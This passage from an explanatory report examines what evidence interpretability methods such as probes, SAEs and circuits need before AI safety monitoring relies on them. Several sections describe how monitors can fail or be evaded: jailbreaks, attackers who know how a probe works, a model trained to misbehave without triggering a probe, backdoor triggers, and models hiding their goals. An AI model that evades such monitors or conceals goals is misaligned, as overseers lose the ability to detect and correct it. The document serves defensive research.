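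The disagreement is largely about timing. If complete explanations are many years away, they will come too late to help with the models companies are deploying now, and a probe that catches most attacks is worth having in the meantime. If Cammarata is right that complete explanations are close, moving researchers to short-term work could delay the only approach that might support strong guarantees. Anthropic's team has not moved entirely to short-term work, since Lindsey also lists basic research on how models think and how their training generalises among its current priorities.

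## What should a method have to show before safety depends on it?

Developers can use a probe without fully understanding the model it reads, as long as they don't rely on it for more than the evidence supports. That limit is often hard to judge, because researchers use words such as "mechanism" and "encodes" for findings from very different kinds of experiment. *Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to match each claim to the experiment behind it.

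### Three rungs of evidence

Joshi and colleagues use the causal ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its first rung is association, meaning that two things occur together. The second is intervention, where changing one thing changes another. The third is the counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung can't by itself support a claim on a higher rung. Joshi and colleagues' main example is a model that refuses some requests.

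| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
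| Counterfactual | For this successful jailbreak, what change would have made the model refuse? | The change would have worked on this prompt | The same change would work on other prompts |

The first rung shows only that a probe can extract information from the model, while the second shows that the model uses it. Even a successful intervention may not reveal the whole mechanism. If erasing one direction cuts refusals of harmful prompts from 90 to 20 per cent, the direction matters for those prompts, but the remaining refusals suggest that another mechanism also produces them.

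The third rung is more debatable. Joshi and colleagues think most interpretability experiments can't reach it, because a counterfactual requires a model of everything that stays fixed when one thing changes. A doctor can't replay a patient's week without the drug, but researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with only one activation changed, so they can answer some counterfactual questions directly. Questions about concepts are harder, because nobody knows exactly which change to the activations would amount to "the model recognised that this request was harmful". Joshi and colleagues list the question of when patching gives a true counterfactual answer as open.

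### Ruling out other explanations

Even the right kind of experiment can fit several explanations. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence and the stated assumptions leave only one possible answer, or several whose differences don't matter for the purpose.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give an example from machine translation. A model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish has to choose between a masculine and a feminine form. In an artificial dataset, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that causes the model to choose the masculine form. If the neuron responds to doctors, the model is choosing gender by profession, which is a bias. If it responds to men, there is no problem. To find out which, the researchers need sentences about female doctors or male teachers, because more data of the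 same kind can't separate the two explanations.

What researchers can learn about a model depends on how they can interact with it. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at or weighing the filings reveals no difference, but a magnet does.

A low reconstruction error doesn't show that an SAE has found the right directions, either. Suppose a network's activations vary along one direction for speech and another for music. A pair of directions that each mix speech and music can rebuild the activations equally well. The sparsity penalty rules out many such mixtures but doesn't guarantee a unique solution, which fits the finding that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features.

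Some uses of a method tolerate more ambiguity than others. According to Joshi and colleagues, a classifier only needs a representation in which a straight boundary separates the two classes, so mixed features may be good enough. Steering needs the right group of directions for a concept. Editing one piece of a model's knowledge needs the individual direction, because changing a mixture would also change something else. An SAE that is good enough for a monitor may therefore be too ambiguous to use for removing dangerous knowledge.

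### Taking a result to new conditions

Transportability is the question of when a causal result from one setting holds in another. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory requires researchers to state how the two settings differ and whether the differences affect the result.

In a simple case, a steering vector works on 80 per cent of short prompts and 20 per cent of long ones. If 90 per cent of the test prompts are short, its overall success rate in testing is

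0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

If only 10 per cent of the prompts in the deployed system are short, the expected rate is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

The developer can predict this drop without testing the vector in deployment, but only if prompt length is the one relevant difference and the researchers reported the two rates separately. The calculation fails if users also write in another language, or if attackers choose the long prompts on which the vector works worst. Joshi and colleagues note that most interpretability researchers have not adopted these tools. Even without the formal theory, separate results for each kind of input are much more useful to a developer than an average alone.

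### An audit of published claims

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often interpretability papers claim more than their experiments support. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and rated both the rung of each claim's method and the rung of its wording. For example, ablation is on the second rung, but they put the phrase "the circuit" on the third because it can imply that no other circuit performs the task.

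Claude Opus 4.5 made the main ratings, with human oversight. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5 per cent) were worded on a higher rung than their method. For 23 of these, the wording was two rungs higher, typically because researchers had trained a probe and then written that the model "encodes" something.

Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, then rated the same claims using fixed instructions. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the method, above the 0.6 threshold they had set in advance, but only 0.56 for the wording. The share of claims rated as going beyond their evidence ranged from 34 per cent (DeepSeek V3) to 66 per cent (Mistral Large), with Opus 4.5 at 42 per cent. "About half" is therefore a rough estimate, and the models may share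 biases because they learned from much of the same text.

The result also depends on how one reads a few common verbs. The audit instructions place "encodes" on the third rung, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, so a researcher could follow the checklist and still fail the audit. The raters also scored "may encode" the same as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues state that they measured how readers could misunderstand the wording, not whether the findings were wrong.

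Despite these problems, the audit suggests that security papers can report how well a method works without making claims about what the model represents. Papers on circuits had the highest average rate of mismatches (64 per cent), and papers on applied or production systems had the lowest (35 per cent). Joshi and colleagues single out two papers for careful wording, including the study of Gemini's cyberattack probes. In that study, Kramár and colleagues reported how many attacks the probes missed, and did not need to claim that Gemini "represents" an attack.

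### Does the method find structure in a random network?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They ran a standard analysis, deliberately without correcting for making many comparisons at once, and found places in the fish's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems.

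One demonstration used BERT, an early transformer, with random weights, so it had learned nothing. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for activation patterns that correlated with whether a review was positive. Many correlations passed the usual test of statistical significance, and a probe trained on the activations did better than guessing.

Chance explains the correlations. If researchers test 600 patterns and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false positive on each, they should expect about 30 false positives. A standard correction for multiple testing removes them. The probe needs a different control. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews even though the network has no concept of a negative review.

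Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend applying the same method to a trained network and a randomised copy. If a probe is 85 per cent accurate on the trained network and 80 per cent on the random one, training added only 5 of the 35 percentage points by which the probe beats guessing. Researchers can also randomise just one block of layers, rotate the activations at random, or use a partly trained copy. Each control tests something different. Randomising one block, for instance, tests whether the finding depends on what that block learned.

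SAEs can fail this kind of test. According to Méloux and colleagues, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found features that looked interpretable. Joshi and colleagues add, citing the same work, that automatic scores for feature descriptions can be high even on random structure. A good label and a high score therefore aren't enough to show that the model learned the concept, though this doesn't mean that all features found in trained models are artefacts.

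According to Méloux and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that causal abstraction, which uses interventions to match a network to a simpler algorithm, can also produce explanations of random networks. If the method of matching is flexible enough, researchers can make almost any algorithm fit.

Méloux and colleagues describe random-network tests as a low bar, and a method that passes can still give the wrong explanation. They give two reasons. With probes and SAEs, many explanations often fit the same data, so it helps to restrict the allowed explanations, for example by requiring simpler probes. With circuits, the network itself may contain several pathways that could each produce the behaviour, so researchers need more precise interventions to tell them apart.

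For some security tools, the right control is a fully trained model without the flaw the tool is meant to detect, rather than a random network. In the AuditBench exercise, steering models towards honesty often made them report faults they didn't have. A random network would not reveal this problem because it outputs only gibberish.

### Five dimensions of an explanation

Barez and colleagues propose judging mechanistic explanations on five dimensions. Attribution faithfulness is whether the components a method ranks as important affect the output. Completeness is how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for. Stability is whether researchers get the same explanation after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a new seed. Researchers test causal validity through interventions. Human interpretability is whether people can understand the explanation well enough to use it.

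Researchers can put numbers on causal claims about a circuit by ablating parts of the model. Suppose the model's average logit difference on a task is 2.0. It falls to 0.5 when they ablate the proposed circuit, and only to 1.6 when they ablate everything else.

necessity = (2.0 − 0.5) / 2.0 = 0.75

sufficiency = 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.8

Sufficiency is the faithfulness score from the circuit studies, for the case where a model with everything ablated scores zero. The researchers then paraphrase the prompt in three ways and ablate the circuit each time. The logit difference falls by 1.5 on the first paraphrase, 1.5 on the second and 0 on the third. If consistency is the share of paraphrases on which the effect appears, then

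consistency = 2 / 3 = 0.67

The circuit has no effect on the third paraphrase, although these scores look respectable. A monitor that watched this circuit could miss every request in that form. For security, the worst result is more informative than the average because an attacker needs to find only one form that the monitor misses.

The score also depends on the formula. Another common way to measure consistency is to divide the standard deviation of the effects by their mean and subtract the result from 1. For the same three effects, this gives 0.29. If a standard required a consistency of 0.6, the circuit would pass or fail depending on the formula used.

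A component can be important and still have low necessity. The name movers in the IOI circuit have a necessity of only 0.05 because backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. A "circuit" that contains the whole model has perfect necessity and sufficiency but explains nothing, so researchers should report a circuit's size along with its scores.

The five dimensions should not be combined into one average. An explanation that scores 1 on four dimensions and 0 on causal validity would average 0.8, even though nobody has shown that the components it names do anything. The dimensions can also conflict. Adding neurons makes an explanation more complete, but no person could follow one with hundreds of thousands.

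### A sequence of tests for security use

Researchers already know many of the tests that a security tool needs. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists common mistakes in interpretability studies and a remedy for each. The remedies include running the method on null baselines such as random models, evaluating it on unselected examples and reporting the failures, trying data that differ from the original set, and using interventions to confirm correlations.

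These remedies cover much of the laboratory testing a tool needs, but a security tool also has to work against opponents and after deployment. The sequence below adds tests for both. Its order is a synthesis, chosen so that weak methods fail before they reach the most demanding tests. The last column shows which steps are published recommendations and which are inferred from failures in earlier studies.

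| Test | What the developer should show | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer cases | The tool finds known mechanisms or planted flaws, and finds nothing in suitable controls | Lan and colleagues; Méloux and colleagues |
| Natural tasks | It explains or predicts behaviour that nobody planted, on examples that nobody selected | Lan and colleagues for unselected examples; the rest is synthesis |
| New data | It still works when topic, style, length and format change | Lan and colleagues |
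| Several models | It works on models that differ in size, family and training | Sheshadri and colleagues for varied training; the rest is synthesis |
| Informed opponents | It still works when people who know how it operates try to defeat it | Synthesis |
| Live monitoring | The developer can detect when it stops working, and retests it after every model update | Lan and colleagues for retesting when a benchmark proves unrepresentative; the rest is synthesis |

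Even if a method passes on several models, the developer still has to test each new probe on the model it will monitor.

The test with informed opponents depends on the threat. If the danger is misuse, the opponents should be people who know what the probe detects and can send many prompts. The developer should report how many of these people get past the probe within a fixed number of attempts, not just the share of single attempts it blocks. If the danger is a model that hides its own behaviour, testing with prompts isn't enough. Researchers could also train a copy of the model to behave badly without activating the probe, and check whether any other tool still detects the behaviour.

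A developer can detect when a probe gets worse on unlabelled live traffic by mixing in test requests whose correct labels are known. A probe that catches 99 per cent of harmful requests should catch about 297 of 300 harmful test requests. If its true rate falls to 91 per cent, it will catch about 273, a difference much too large to be chance. This works only for the kinds of attack the developer thinks to include, so the test requests need regular additions from real incidents.

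A probe needs retesting after each model update because even a little further training can move the direction that the probe reads. The developer can keep a fixed set of labelled examples for this, but should also hold some back from the people who build the probes. Otherwise they may gradually tune the probes to the test.

How many of the six tests a method needs to pass depends on how it is used. If an investigator checks each of its suggestions with a separate experiment, success on known and natural cases may be enough. A monitor that decides whether to block a request should pass all six. Claiming that a model has no hidden goal requires more evidence still, because even a tool that passes all six tests could miss a goal unlike any that researchers have planted or observed.

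### Shared reviews and scientific standards

A developer could run such tests privately, but outsiders would have to trust the results. Lan and colleagues want the research community to check claims together and to keep checking them after publication. They point to the dispute over how small networks learn group operations, in which both conflicting papers had passed peer review.

They propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts, criticisms and partial results that would not make a paper on their own. Much of this knowledge already exists, scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private messages. Users would turn recurring lessons into guidelines and revise them as evidence changes. The platform would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and warn everyone following a claim if one of its assumptions turned out to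 be false.

This last feature could be especially useful for security. A company's argument that its model is safe might depend on a probe, which depends on a claim about one layer, which depends on a single experiment. Without this feature, a failed replication of that experiment would be easy to miss. But the platform is only a proposal, and it would need many active users to work. Checking other people's work currently does little for a researcher's career, and Lan and colleagues hope that public portfolios of reviews would give researchers a reason to contribute. Outsiders also can't replicate experiments on closed models, where the checks matter most.

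Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive before anyone reviews them, and they connect each standard to a use. Developers who want to repair a fault need a falsifiable claim about its cause, so that a failed repair counts against the claim. To detect faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, developers need a method that finds the same mechanism each time. To prevent failures, they need explanations that predict which inputs will cause them.

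SAE features often fall short of the first standard. Lee and colleagues point out that changing one feature can affect several behaviours, that the same change can have different effects on similar inputs, and that several features can seem to control the same behaviour. When an intervention fails, researchers can therefore always blame the context or choose another feature. Lee and colleagues also cite a refusal feature that was identified on chat-formatted data and did not generalise to ordinary web text, so even a reproducible result may hold only for one kind of data.

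The predictive standard is probably the most useful for a developer, because it is the hardest to satisfy with a plausible story. Researchers could examine a model, write down which inputs they expect it to fail on, and only then run it. Lee and colleagues describe a historical example. Models for natural language inference were supposed to classify whether one sentence follows from another, but many could produce the right answer from only one of the two. People discovered this shortcut by experimenting with the inputs. An interpretability tool would prove useful if it revealed the next such shortcut before testers found it.

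The two proposals would work best together. The standards of Lee and colleagues would make claims precise enough that researchers could tell when one had failed. Researchers would still have to check the claims, and the platform would give them a place to record failures. Neither proposal would guarantee that a result on average data holds in the worst case.

### Guarantees from physics

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want to develop such guarantees using renormalisation, a set of techniques from physics. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking each molecule, and renormalisation helps explain when such simplifications work. It replaces a detailed description with a coarser one step by step and tracks which details still matter.

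The physicist averages over the finest details, then rescales what remains so that it still gives the right large-scale measurements. Each time this is repeated, some quantities shrink and others grow. After ten steps, a quantity that halves each time has about a thousandth of its original influence and is safe to ignore, while one that doubles has about a thousand times its original influence. Physicists call the shrinking quantities irrelevant and the growing ones relevant.

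Greenspan and colleagues want to find similar scales inside neural networks. They point to the way that a larger SAE can split one feature for "scientist" into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Someone monitoring for dangerous chemistry might need only the coarse feature. A guarantee would take the form

|behaviour of the full model − behaviour predicted by the coarse description| ≤ ε

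for every input of a stated kind, where ε is a small number. A developer who had such a bound wouldn't have to explain every neuron, because the bound would limit the harm that the unexplained part could do. Interpretability could then support claims that something is absent.

No such bound exists yet for a language model. Greenspan and colleagues present a research agenda that aims for guarantees "or at least diagnostics". They don't claim that neural networks can be renormalised in the strict sense used in physics. It is also unclear which scale to use. In a gas the scale is distance, but in a language model it could be the length of a passage, the size of an SAE, or something nobody has defined yet.

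An attacker can look for the small details that a coarse description leaves out, a problem physicists don't face when they average over the molecules in a gas. A backdoor is an extreme case, since one unusual word in the prompt can completely change what the model does. In the language of renormalisation, the trigger would be a relevant detail, and a successful theory would have to identify it as one. If the theory assumes typical inputs, its guarantee won't cover the inputs that an attacker chooses.

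The proofs about group-operation networks gave a useful guarantee for fewer than half of the networks, even with a complete list of correct answers, which doesn't exist for a chatbot. Similar guarantees for chatbots are therefore still far off. They would be valuable enough to justify the research, but developers can't base current safety decisions on them.

### Cost, thresholds and the pragmatic view

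The most obvious objection to demanding more evidence is the expense. Checking the wording of papers is cheap. Joshi and colleagues spent about $139 in total on the eight language models they used for their repeat ratings. Testing methods on the largest models is more expensive, and Lan and colleagues accept that exhaustive tests would take too much compute. Full retesting could also delay urgent fixes if a company updates its model every few weeks. A reasonable compromise is to run a short set of tests after each update, and the full sequence when the short tests show a change or the developer wants to use the tool for a more serious decision.

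Thresholds are harder to set. Researchers have required circuits to keep 80 per cent of a model's performance, counted SAE features as shared when their similarity was at least 0.7, and asked for agreement of 0.6 between raters, but other values would have been just as easy to defend. Lan and colleagues respond that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that the community should remove any it can't justify. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

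Developers can make security thresholds less arbitrary by starting from the decision they have to make. If a company receives 10 million requests a day and can review 1,000 alarms, its monitor can flag at most one request in 10,000. That sets the acceptable rate of false alarms without a convention for what counts as a good score. The acceptable rate of missed attacks depends on how much harm one attack could do and what other defences exist. These judgements are still uncertain, but people can debate them by comparing consequences. No similar calculation exists for how complete a circuit should be.

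Pragmatists object that most of this is unnecessary. In their view, which Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind adopted in 2025, researchers should choose a task that stands in for the real goal and test whether their method beats simple alternatives. If a probe catches more attacks than a language model at the same cost, the developer should use it, even if no one can say what it detects.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed there and fail in the real situation. They cite probes on SAE features, which failed when the data changed, and argue that identifiability makes such failures predictable. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that failure by testing, and the causal explanation came afterwards. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that using their framework to predict failures in advance remains future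 work. Until someone does this, testing on many kinds of data is the more dependable way to find where a method fails.

The pragmatic view is therefore mostly right about monitors for misuse, where people can label examples and count the mistakes. Every such evaluation should compare the interpretability method with simple baselines, to show whether it is worth the extra effort. But even the best available method may be too weak to rely on alone, as with a probe that misses 30 per cent of attacks when the baseline misses 50 per cent.

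The view is much weaker for hidden goals and for claims that a model has none, because developers can compare methods only on stand-ins such as planted flaws or instructed lies. A method could beat every baseline on those tests and still miss a real hidden goal.
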